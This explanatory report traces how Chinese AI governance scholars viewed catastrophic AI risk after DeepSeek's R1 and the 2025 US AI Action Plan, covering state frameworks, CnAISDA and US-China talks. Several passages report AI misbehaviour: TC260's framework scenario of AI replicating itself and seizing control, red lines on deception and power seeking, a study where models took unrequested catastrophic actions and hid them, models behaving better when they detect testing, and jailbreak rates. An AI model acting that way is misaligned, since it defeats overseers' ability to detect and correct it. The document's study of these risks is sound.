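# Chinese scholars on catastrophic AI risk after DeepSeek and the 2025 turn in US policy

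## Who the scholars are and what they said before 2025

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI will do harm on a very large scale, up to threatening human survival. Chinese specialists in law, public policy and international relations have played a growing part in the debate about it since 2023. Some fear misuse, in which people use AI for cyberattacks or to make weapons. Others fear loss of control (失控), in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it. Both fears are mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. At the end of 2024, American companies still led in building these models.

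In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that competed with the best American ones. On 23 July the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race." After these two events, did Chinese scholars worry less about catastrophe, worry as much as before, or start to worry about something else?

DeepSeek's success and the turn in US policy could each have made these scholars more cautious about AI or less. A country that is catching up has reason to want fewer restrictions. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, noted how often Chinese scholars and policy advisers repeat an old Party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." But a country with its own frontier models also has more reason to fear an accident, because its own companies could now cause one. Xue Lan, a policy scholar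 at Tsinghua University, told the newsletter Pekingnology that China now belongs to the "leading group" in AI and therefore has a responsibility to explore the way forward. The US Action Plan declares a race, which makes restraint look like a disadvantage but also gives China an opening to present itself as the responsible power.

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Chinese AI policy alternates between control and growth, depending on how the leadership rates the country's technological and economic position. Rules loosened from 2022 to early 2025, when China was behind. By that logic, DeepSeek's success should have allowed tighter control, although Singer and Sheehan also report that it sped up the adoption of AI. The theory is a poor guide to scholars' opinions. Their warnings grew louder in 2023 and 2024 while regulators were loosening the rules,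 so a change in the rules can't be used as evidence that scholars' fears have changed.

### The scholars and their ties to the state

This small group of scholars is centered at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xue Lan heads its Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks. Xiao Qian is the center's deputy director, and Sun Chenghao runs its program on the United States and Europe. Several of the Tsinghua scholars later built CnAISDA, the network China launched in February 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

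Cai Cuihong studies cyberspace and US-China relations at Fudan University in Shanghai. Zhou Hui and Zhao Hai work at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy. Zhou specializes in internet law and led the drafting of a model AI law, while Zhao works on international politics. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a think tank under the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. Unlike the others, Zeng Yi is a scientist who works on brain-inspired AI, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He belongs with the governance scholars because so much of his public work is on governance, including seats on China's national AI governance committee, a UNESCO expert group on AI ethics and the UN's advisory body on AI.

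These scholars have ties to the government but are not officials. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) says that policy ideas in China often reach the government mainly through academics, and that research priorities stay close to national ones because university presidents are generally Party officials. Sheehan adds that academics fill the government's advisory bodies, while Chinese executives are much less eager than American ones to shape public debate. Advisers' wording can evidently reach the top leadership. In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry, chaired by Xue, published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control." Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 contains almost the same words, though that does not prove that the committee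 persuaded anyone.

The same closeness makes public statements harder to interpret. Logogram's research blog post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that Chinese experts rarely contradict Party guidelines, and that prominent ones occasionally repeat a message on instruction. They have considerable room to speak freely where the leadership has not yet settled its view. The post also rejects the suspicion that Chinese safety talk is a show for foreigners, because most of the remarks it collects were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences. This is a good argument about the computer scientists the post covers, but a weaker one about the governance scholars, since much of what they said about catastrophe before 2025 appeared in English op-eds, UN briefings and statements signed jointly with foreigners.

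Officials, company leaders and computer scientists should be counted separately. A minister speaks for the state and may call for human control of AI to gain a place in international talks. Executives have products to sell and regulators to satisfy. Computer scientists are separate because they began discussing the risk earlier and were often more alarmed. Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory and has lectured the Politburo on AI, coauthored a 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Gao and colleagues wrote that if such a system set off an "intelligence explosion" by improving itself, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic." Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, told a Shanghai conference in July 2024 that "we are going to be eliminated" if humans do nothing.

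Grouping those remarks with the writings of lawyers and former diplomats makes the lawyers and diplomats seem more frightened than they were. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compiled public statements up to mid-2024 and found that an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars had voiced concern about existential risk. They searched for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, so we cannot use their collection to estimate how small the minority was.

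### Telling a change of view from a change of words

A scholar's views can be compared from year to year by how prominent catastrophic risk is in their writing, which hazard they fear, how severe and how near they think it is, and what remedy they propose.

Concern has weakened if the same people, addressing similar audiences, raise catastrophic risk less often, call it remote or exaggerated, or drop remedies that would bind developers. It has held if the hazard, severity and remedy they describe stay roughly the same. It has changed form if it remains as prominent and as grave but shifts to a different hazard or remedy, for example if a scholar who feared runaway AI comes to fear terrorists with AI-designed pathogens, or gives up on a treaty and turns to technical standards. Replacing extinction with data leaks would count as weakening, because data leaks are less severe. Silence is poor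 evidence either way, because someone who wrote about extinction in 2023 and chip exports in 2025 may have had a different assignment.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security," so a text about AI *anquan* may concern accidents, attacks on computer systems, political control of content, or all three. In September 2024 a state standards committee released a document officially titled "AI Safety Governance Framework" in English. The state news agency Xinhua reported its release in *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), translating the same word as "security." A reader who counts English texts about "AI safety" would include the first and miss the second.

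The meaning of *anquan* is usually clear from context. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting at which Party leaders set economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan points out that the clause appears in a passage on disaster response, near food and drug safety and biosecurity, while the plenum's decision covers AI-generated content in another section. He concludes that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though which ones remained unclear. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI Governance and China's Approach"), a consultation draft from about 2024 by Xue's institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, says that agreement on a definition of safe and trustworthy AI will be hard to reach soon. It lists the split between threats to human survival and ordinary risks as one of the dividing lines.

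### What the scholars had said by the end of 2024

Zeng Yi was the most alarmed of these scholars. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and in May he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In June the state-run newspaper Global Times published Zeng (2023), *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, under a headline that called for urgent global regulation. A month later he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. His reason was that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind," and he thought that doing so might take decades. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects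 these statements, along with a March 2024 interview in which Zeng warned that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. MIRI, an American group that campaigns on extinction risk, chose quotations that show Chinese willingness to cooperate. This selection does little to distort Zeng's views, because he expressed much the same ones repeatedly.

Xue Lan and Fu Ying put their views on record mostly in joint texts. Xue coauthored *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Bengio, Hinton and others. *Managing extreme AI risks* first circulated in October 2023 and appeared in *Science* in May 2024. It covers large-scale social harm, malicious use and "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems," and proposes that big technology companies spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

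Xue and Fu also signed statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial ("Track 2") talks between experts. The computer scientists Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley started the series in Oxford in October 2023, and further meetings followed in Beijing in March 2024 and Venice later that year. The Beijing participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes." Chinese governance scholars signed nothing stronger before DeepSeek about how severe or how near the risks were. The participants also agreed on five red lines, which *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) lists as autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, assistance with weapons, cyberattacks, and deception.

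Xue's signature shows what he was willing to endorse, but a speech he gave the same month is better evidence of what concerned him. On 24 March 2024, also the month of the Beijing dialogue, he spoke at a forum that a State Council think tank held for Chinese officials and foreign executives. The organizers' summary, China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024) ("Symposium on AI Development and Governance"), lists five problems he raised. Governance moves more slowly than technology. Governments and companies each lack information that the other holds, and sometimes share a "common ignorance." Misuse is much cheaper than protection against it. International bodies overlap and may contradict one another. Finally, rivalry between China and the United States hinders efforts to address all the other problems. His remedies were more safety research with foreign partners, agile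 governance, self-regulation by companies, stronger global governance and cooperation with Washington.

Neither extinction nor the red lines appear in that account of Xue's remarks. Zhang Ya-Qin, on the same panel, did raise the red lines and asked countries to treat them as a shared problem. The summary is short, and an editor may have cut something. Even so, Xue seems to have spoken about catastrophe differently to scientists than to a policy audience, so anyone who compares a 2024 IDAIS statement with a 2026 policy speech will see a retreat that may never have happened.

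Sun Chenghao's views were much further from Zeng's. On 28 May 2024 he and a CISS colleague published *Keeping the genie bottled* (Sun and Zhang 2024) in the state newspaper China Daily. They described the dangers of AI from China's point of view as information warfare, leaks of state intelligence and company data, and false or harmful content. They listed "uncontrollable weapons" only among American worries, and gave more space to export controls and Washington's technology alliances than to any hazard. They proposed regular US-China dialogue, small pilot projects in areas of common concern, and joint work on risk assessment "to avoid uncontrollable risks." Sun showed little concern here about AI escaping human control, so it will be a real change if he later writes about it.

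His center was nevertheless following the foreign debate. Tsinghua CISS's *国际智库及媒体对人工智能国际治理动态分析* (2023), a bulletin on foreign think tank and media coverage of AI governance, summarized an American argument that governments should nationalize AI because it might get out of control. The first issue of 2024 came out only in November, and Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024) previewed a meeting of foreign AI safety institutes. CISS researchers had therefore encountered these arguments before 2025, though summarizing other people's fears doesn't mean they shared them.

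Legal experts led by CASS issued a model AI law in August 2023 and a second version in April 2024, and a rival group of scholars published its own draft in March 2024. Both groups mainly wanted to promote AI development. Zhou, Ng and Tse report that the drafts between them included licenses for models with certain risky profiles, a new government agency, special oversight of large foundation models, and a clause on aligning AGI with human values. The CASS text also offered tax credits for safety work. Catastrophe was at most one of many concerns, but the proposals would constrain developers more than those in Sun's article or Xue's forum talk, because a regulator could refuse a license.

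This baseline contains no dated warning from Cai Cuihong, Zhao Hai or CICIR, and nothing from Xiao Qian before April 2025, when Xiao wrote of "the existential risks of AI." Their later statements alone therefore cannot show that their views had changed.

### What the state had put on paper

China's government had already signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 28 other parties including the United States and the European Union, at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023. The signatories recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional," from frontier models. The declaration imposed no duties, and Sheehan notes that Beijing also signed because it feared being excluded from international rule-making. The declaration is decent evidence of what China was willing to say alongside other governments.

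TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) is a better measure of domestic thinking. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead AI regulator. The framework sorts 26 risks into groups, and the last risk, listed under "ethical risks," is that AI may become uncontrollable in the future. The official English version describes AI acquiring resources on its own, replicating itself, becoming self-aware and "attempting to seize control from humans." The Chinese wording is more cautious. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) translates the opening of this passage as "it is not ruled out that" AI could do these things, where the official translation has "there is a risk."

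A table at the end of the framework matches each risk with technical countermeasures. For uncontrollable AI it lists only one, which is that systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors should have efficient emergency controls. The framework does not call for testing models for self-replication or deception. TC260 also warned that AI could greatly lower the skill that non-experts need to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It asked developers to keep sensitive data from those fields out of training sets and to improve their ability to trace how customers use their systems. The committee's practical measures in 2024 were therefore aimed more at misuse than at runaway AI. The phrase "loss of control" appears elsewhere in the English text, but it refers to ordinary malfunctions in things like self-driving cars and power supply, which is one more reason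 not to judge concern by counting words.

A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), calls this passage China's first explicit loss-of-control scenario. A sharper version followed in September 2025. The passage was the first to spell out such a scenario in full, but not the first Chinese warning about these risks. Wasil and Durgin record that in February 2024 the same committee told providers of generative AI to be careful with models able to deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves, though it again gave no concrete measures. In November 2023 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, had noted that loss of control over large models could end in catastrophe.

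Talks with Washington produced less. On 14 May 2024 the two governments met in Geneva for their first official dialogue on AI. Watson (2024), in *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*, reported that the American side raised China's misuse of AI. According to AP's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024), the Chinese side protested against American "restrictions and pressure." Brookings' later analysis, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, attributes the limited results to a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. This can be only part of the explanation, because Watson also lists the science ministry, the industry ministry and the CAC in the Chinese delegation. Although a foreign ministry official led that delegation, the two sides could have quarrelled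 over chips whoever attended. In August they discussed a second round.

The one substantive agreement came at the end of the Biden presidency, when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Sullivan (2024), in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, said the two countries had never made this statement before. A Reuters story in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the point. The commitment concerns what militaries delegate to machines and does not address models that escape from their developers or help novices build weapons, the two dangers that the IDAIS signatories had described in Beijing eight months earlier.

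## DeepSeek's breakthrough and the first half of 2025

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, on 20 January 2025. R1 is also open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. Singer and Sheehan write that China's leaders seemed surprised by their own developers' success. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the leaders had seen China as trying to catch up, and American export controls on chips had threatened to keep it behind. After R1, they believed that Chinese companies had largely closed the gap.

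### What the leadership did with the news

Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping each met DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, in the weeks that followed. State-owned companies and local governments hurried to install DeepSeek's models. Doctors used them to help draw up treatment plans, and officials used them in searches for missing people. Much of this was part of "AI+," a campaign to spread AI through traditional industries. Singer and Sheehan call it a "policy meme" because it made the leadership's wishes clear to everyone without giving any ministry a specific job. Liaoning, a province with a lot of heavy industry, promised an AI sector worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. The campaign dates from 2024, so DeepSeek sped up a drive for adoption that was already under way.

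Meanwhile, the economy was weak. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI startups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier, and a shortage of advanced chips may have delayed DeepSeek's next model. Singer and Sheehan point out that technological confidence and economic growth had not moved in opposite directions since 2017, which made it hard to predict whether Beijing would tighten or loosen its rules. Some controls on DeepSeek itself did tighten. Provincial authorities reportedly screened its investors, and some employees reportedly handed in their passports. These measures protect secrets and talent and are unrelated to catastrophic risk.

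In 2023 and 2024 the State Council announced that a draft AI law would go to the legislature. But its 2025 plan, published in May, mentions only "legislative work for the healthy development of AI," according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025). Concordia AI is a Beijing AI safety organization, and its newsletter is the fullest English record of what Chinese experts said about AI safety in these months. Its editors look for signs of concern, so the newsletter is a good source for individual statements but a poor guide to how common they were.

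The same issue describes three national standards for generative AI, which regulators completed on 25 April. The standards cover 31 risks, including discrimination and violations of "core socialist values," but leave out the dangers of frontier models. An early preparatory text had mentioned deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons. The drafters cut that passage from the version they published in 2024, before DeepSeek's success, so that success does not explain the omission.

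Senior officials spoke about AI risk more often and in more detail. On 21 January Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier and one of the seven men on the Politburo Standing Committee, addressed the World Economic Forum in Davos. He described unchecked international competition in AI as a "gray rhino," an expression for a likely danger that people ignore, and promised that China "will not engage in reckless international competition." He also compared safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver can't accelerate with confidence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes that no Chinese leader had used "gray rhino" for AI competition before, and that government action tended to follow when officials had used it about finance.

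Ding spoke the day after R1 came out and a week before it shook financial markets, so his warning can hardly have been a response to DeepSeek. The danger he described was rivalry itself, which a country under export controls has a diplomatic reason to criticize. The speech is good evidence that a top leader was willing to link AI competition with disaster, but much weaker evidence of what kind of disaster he expected.

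In February the government added AI safety to the risks that officials must monitor under its revised National Emergency Response Plan, alongside animal epidemics and cybersecurity. On 25 April the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025), Xi called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, tax incentives, and wide industrial use of AI. He also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Concordia AI thinks that DeepSeek's success may have prompted the session. The official summary is too general to show which dangers the members had in mind.

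### Reasons to worry less

DeepSeek's success gave Chinese scholars good reasons to play down catastrophic risk. While the leading models were American, calling for restraint at the frontier did China little harm. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, restraint would mean slowing down a Chinese company that the country was celebrating. DeepSeek had also released its model for free, which allowed its admirers to present Chinese AI as more generous and transparent than the closed American kind. Scholars who depend on the government's goodwill would also hesitate to dampen the enthusiasm.

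Pride in DeepSeek is easy to find. In *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* ("Technological Breakthroughs and Reflections on Risk in the AI Era"), the Fudan University philosopher Wang Xingfu (2025) wrote in March that DeepSeek's performance, low cost and free release had amazed the world. Wang credited the company with an "AI enlightenment" (AI 启蒙) of the whole Chinese public and noted that it had frightened American competitors and investors. The essay is also partly about risk, so Wang evidently did not think a national success made the subject inappropriate.

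A 3 June essay on the website China-US Focus by a researcher at CICIR, the state security ministry's think tank, fits the argument better. According to the site's summary, US-China competition in AI "boils down to development ability," American advantages "are no longer secure," and what matters is who will lead in the long run. In December 2024, the head of an office at CICIR's national security research center had published a very different essay. According to Concordia AI, that essay rejected developing first and governing later, accepted that scientific innovations could set off catastrophes, and recommended steps to keep AI from being misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It did not discuss loss of control.

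These two essays are consistent with CICIR having become less concerned about catastrophe once China caught up, but they are weak evidence for it. They are by different people on different subjects, and the June essay appeared on a site devoted to US-China relations. The December essay had also already listed falling behind other countries as a risk to national security.

Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, led the group of scholars that published a rival draft AI law in 2024. On 23 May 2025 she and her colleague He Jiaxin proposed freeing some developers of open models from duties such as registering their algorithms. They argued in part that open models help a country stay technologically independent. Concordia AI reports that they also called open models potential "breeding grounds" for misuse, and would exempt only noncommercial developers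 who publish risk assessments and build in safeguards. Zhang already preferred lighter rules before DeepSeek's R1 gave her a better example to support them. Singer and Sheehan cite her analysis of the 2023 rules on generative AI, which used as its title the Party phrase that failure to develop is the greatest threat to security.

### Reasons to worry more

In 2023 a Chinese expert could assume that the first dangerous model would come from an American lab, whose products the Chinese government blocks for most users in China. After R1, Singer and colleagues argue, poorly understood risks "could arise first in a Chinese lab rather than abroad," and China's leaders would find a danger at home harder to ignore. Open-weight models make the problem worse because a developer can't recall a model once others have downloaded it.

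Technical work gave this argument some support. In April, researchers from China and Singapore tested five open-source models that reason about images as well as text. They found that "jailbreaks," prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, were about 37 percent more likely to work on these models than on the ordinary models they were built on. Training models to reason, the step that had made R1 famous, seemed to make them less safe.

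Chinese companies came closer than Chinese scholars to applying the argument to their own country's models. Researchers at Alibaba's research institute acknowledged in an essay on 10 March that releasing model weights raises the risk of CBRN misuse. Tencent's researchers discussed misuse and loss of control after others adapt an open model in an essay on 26 March. Both companies develop large models, and both groups of researchers defended open release and opposed heavy regulation. They also emphasised sharing responsibility among developers, hosts and users, which Concordia AI suspects might also be a way for the companies to avoid responsibility.

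Lu Chuanying, an international relations specialist at Tongji University in Shanghai, is the governance scholar who most plausibly became more worried in this period, or at least more outspoken. Lu had taken part in unofficial talks with American think tanks on AI and cybersecurity. On 5 February, Lu argued in a journal run by the Party newspaper People's Daily that existential risk and irreversible social harm from AI belong on the national security agenda. Lu warned against putting systems that nobody can explain into nuclear command and control, and proposed a national institution to coordinate safety work among government, industry and researchers, possibly modelled on the American AI Safety Institute. In a talk at Alibaba on 3 April, Lu went further, saying that the existential risk from AI was "more critical" than its risks to national or military security.

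No Chinese governance scholar made a plainer statement in these months, and Lu made it in Chinese to a Party readership and a leading AI company. DeepSeek probably had little to do with the essay, which appeared sixteen days after R1. Lu had probably drafted most of it earlier. According to Concordia AI, Lu's categories of risk resemble those in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey led by Yoshua Bengio, and Lu pointed to warnings by Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Lu's reasons came from international science and did not depend on DeepSeek's success.

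Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argued more from China's new position. *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?* (Xiao, 2025) began with the American columnist Thomas Friedman, who had just visited China and had compared cooperation on AI with Soviet-American nuclear arms control. That comparison only works between equals, and the summary on China-US Focus accordingly describes the United States and China as "the world's two major powers in AI technology" and concludes that they must work together. This is close to Xue Lan's view that being in the leading group brings responsibility. Both scholars treat success as a reason to negotiate about risk, though neither singles out Chinese models as the likely source of a catastrophe.

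By June some scholars were more concerned with Washington than with DeepSeek. In *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?*, Sheng Zhonghua (2025), a researcher at the University of Hong Kong, named Donald Trump's return to the White House as a source of new risks. The essay proposed a "strategic stability dialogue" in which the US and Chinese governments would trade concessions to keep their competition manageable. It came out a month before the American AI Action Plan, so similar proposals made after the plan were not necessarily reactions to it.

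Other warnings were about misuse. On 31 March researchers at a think tank under the science ministry described how people could use AI to design toxins or help a pathogen spread. They wanted China to draw up a list of dual-use technologies and register the institutions and people who work with them. The newsletter had covered similar Chinese articles before R1, so this looks like a continuing interest.

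The warning most obviously connected to DeepSeek was about hacking. In late April, Qi Xiangdong, who chairs a large company that sells protection against hackers, told a conference in Fuzhou that relying too much on AI for decisions would expose users to attack. The Star's *Relying on AI carries risks, cybersecurity expert warns amid China's DeepSeek craze* (2025) describes a nationwide frenzy at the time. Rapid adoption did create new worries, but they were about leaks and break-ins. Counting them as fear of catastrophe misreads *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

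The best way to test whether scholars changed their views after R1 is to compare versions of a text they wrote before and after it. Zhou Hui's group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published version 2.0 of its model AI law in April 2024 and version 3.0 on 29 March 2025, after two months of national excitement about DeepSeek. The new version kept the licensing system for high-risk uses and dropped no major constraint on developers. It added protection for whistleblowers who report serious dangers or falsified safety assessments, and it required public institutions that work with AI to set up ethics reviews. It also made a concession to developers by letting them train open-source models on copyrighted online material unless the creators opt out. This suggests that the group remained concerned about AI's risks, although catastrophe had never been the draft's main subject.

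### The founding of CnAISDA

On 11 February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Xue Lan introduced it, and Yao gave the keynote, which described the growth of technical safety research in China. Fu Ying presented the association at another event in Paris and in a South China Morning Post article the next day, although CnAISDA's website does not mention her.

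CnAISDA has eight founding members:

| Type | Members |
|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| State-backed laboratories | Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute |
| Think tanks under the industry ministry | China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), CAICT |

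CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies. Singer and colleagues, who based their study on dozens of interviews, found that it so far had no separate staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute, by comparison, had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. CnAISDA's phone number and address are at Tsinghua, and its website seems to exist only in English. Several members test AI models, but the association itself does not. Its main jobs are to represent China in talks abroad and to advise the government at home. Making it a network also spared the government from choosing among institutions that had competed for the role. CCID is an unusual member because it has little background in AI and close ties to the chip industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to argue for development.

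Even the name varies with the audience. In English "Safety" comes before "Development," and in Chinese the order is reversed.

The founders' program is more ambitious than their organization. A document they circulated in Paris proposes a UN-centered system in which countries could curb "the proliferation and operation of dangerous models." It calls on scientists and governments to agree on red lines and set early-warning thresholds for AI that might bring "catastrophic or existential risks." The Chinese version is softer. It calls only for early warning (预警) about such systems and does not mention thresholds. The omission matters because a company that crosses a threshold has to answer for it. The Chinese text still includes existential risk, which France and India had left out when they announced their own institutes a few weeks earlier.

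Fu's article was less hopeful. She wrote that "few can see much promise" in scientific collaboration while geopolitical tensions lasted, but asked the leading AI powers to protect some room for work on catastrophic risks. She also disagreed with Bengio, who had warned that releasing powerful models openly could end in catastrophe. She thought open models may be easier to misuse, but that their transparency helps people find faults. Fu had signed statements on existential risk alongside Bengio, and three weeks after R1 she was defending the way DeepSeek releases its models. Of everything said at the launch, her defense of open models is what DeepSeek most plausibly influenced.

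CnAISDA's official standing is unclear. Fu wrote that its founders had set it up "with government support." Singer and colleagues find the claim credible but could not establish which ministry gave the support. They guess that it was the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. State media covered the launch widely, but when Concordia AI reviewed the first three months of the year, it was still waiting for a government representative to publicly endorse the association. In July CnAISDA hosted the first plenary on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event.

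DeepSeek did not cause the founding of CnAISDA. Chinese experts began to want their own AI safety institute after Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several publicly welcomed the idea, and the same month Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network." Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then put themselves forward. In September 2024, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network," a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. The founders therefore had the name at least four months before R1, and the summit calendar is enough to explain the launch date.

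The same is true of the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made on 24 December 2024. (Singer and Sheehan count 16.) The companies promised dedicated safety teams, adversarial testing of their models and research on frontier safety.

Once DeepSeek had shown that Chinese companies could compete, the government could have decided that it no longer needed a safety institute to be taken seriously abroad. Instead, it let CnAISDA launch and let the founders use the word "existential." Singer and colleagues think the founders are sincerely worried about catastrophic risk, while the government mostly wants a seat in international talks. If they are right, the launch shows that the scholars' concern survived DeepSeek's success, but it is weak evidence that the government shares that concern.

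### Andrew Yao on models that deceive

On 24 June 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese AI expert Andrew Yao had warned of "existential risks" from large models that begin to deceive. MIRI quotes the central sentence of his warning: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people."

Yao could cite experimental results, some of them from his own institute at Tsinghua. In March a team that included the institute's vice dean, Xu Wei, had published *Nuclear Deployed*, which ran 14,400 trials of 12 leading language models in simulated crises such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose catastrophic actions that nobody had asked for and then tried to hide them, and models with stronger reasoning often behaved worse. In May a group at Fudan University reported that models sometimes behave more safely when they recognize that someone is testing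 them, and that more capable models do so more often.

In July 2024, Yao told a Shanghai audience that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing. He was no more alarmed in June 2025, but he now described a particular way for things to go wrong. In July 2025 he gave a further reason for concern, that AI systems lack the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms (Jin 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). Yao is a computer scientist, so his warning can't be taken to represent the views of lawyers and diplomats, though he founded CnAISDA with several of them. If R1 contributed to his warning at all, it was probably as another example of a model that reasons well, the kind his colleagues had found more likely to deceive.

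## Reactions to the American AI Action Plan, July to September 2025

Donald Trump returned to the White House on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. He immediately revoked Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Because the turn in US policy and the release of R1 coincided, a change in Chinese scholars' tone in the spring of 2025 could be a response to either.

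### From the January order to "Winning the Race"

On 23 January Trump replaced Biden's order with *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." Agencies had to review their actions under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with this policy. Three of Trump's advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit, where CnAISDA was making its first appearance, that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations."

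The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. It opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI and must win it as it won the space race. The plan directs agencies to find and repeal rules that slow AI down, and to consider limiting AI funding for states whose own rules might hinder it. It also calls for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's past cases against companies. The plan encourages open-weight models because they could become global standards, and lets developers decide whether to release them.

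The plan treats China mostly as an adversary. It calls for American diplomats to counter Chinese influence in the United Nations and other international bodies, and for government testers to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. It also calls for the government to consider tracking the location of advanced chips, extend export controls to the components of chipmaking machines, and press allies to adopt the same controls, using tariffs if necessary.

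The plan keeps parts of the earlier safety agenda. The White House concedes that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and proposes a research program on interpreting and controlling them, led by the Pentagon's research agency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration renamed from the US AI Safety Institute, is to test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Laboratories that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, a requirement the government would enforce. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI listed the testing of frontier models first among the plan's promising recommendations (Bullock 2025, *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*).

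These measures target misuse and foreign interference. According to the plan, research on control is needed because armed forces can't rely on systems they can't predict. The plan does not suggest that such systems might escape from their developers, the danger that most worried Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao.

### Xiao Qian on the American plan

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS argues in *Behind America's New AI Policy* (2025) that Trump, like Biden, wants American leadership in a technology vital to security and the economy, but is pursuing it by different means. The center reposted the essay on 10 September.

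Xiao begins with deregulation, calling the threat to withhold money from states "more assertive and coercive" than the January order. Xiao sees a shift toward "permissionless innovation," in which technological progress takes priority over precautionary oversight. The essay then describes the rush to build data centers, with $500 billion promised for the Stargate program and a plan to quadruple American nuclear power within 25 years. It covers the 100 percent tariff on imported chips that Trump announced in August, and the "try first" culture the administration wants in health care, energy and farming. Xiao also reports military plans for a virtual testing ground for autonomous systems, priority access to commercial computing power during a major conflict, and AI training in military colleges.

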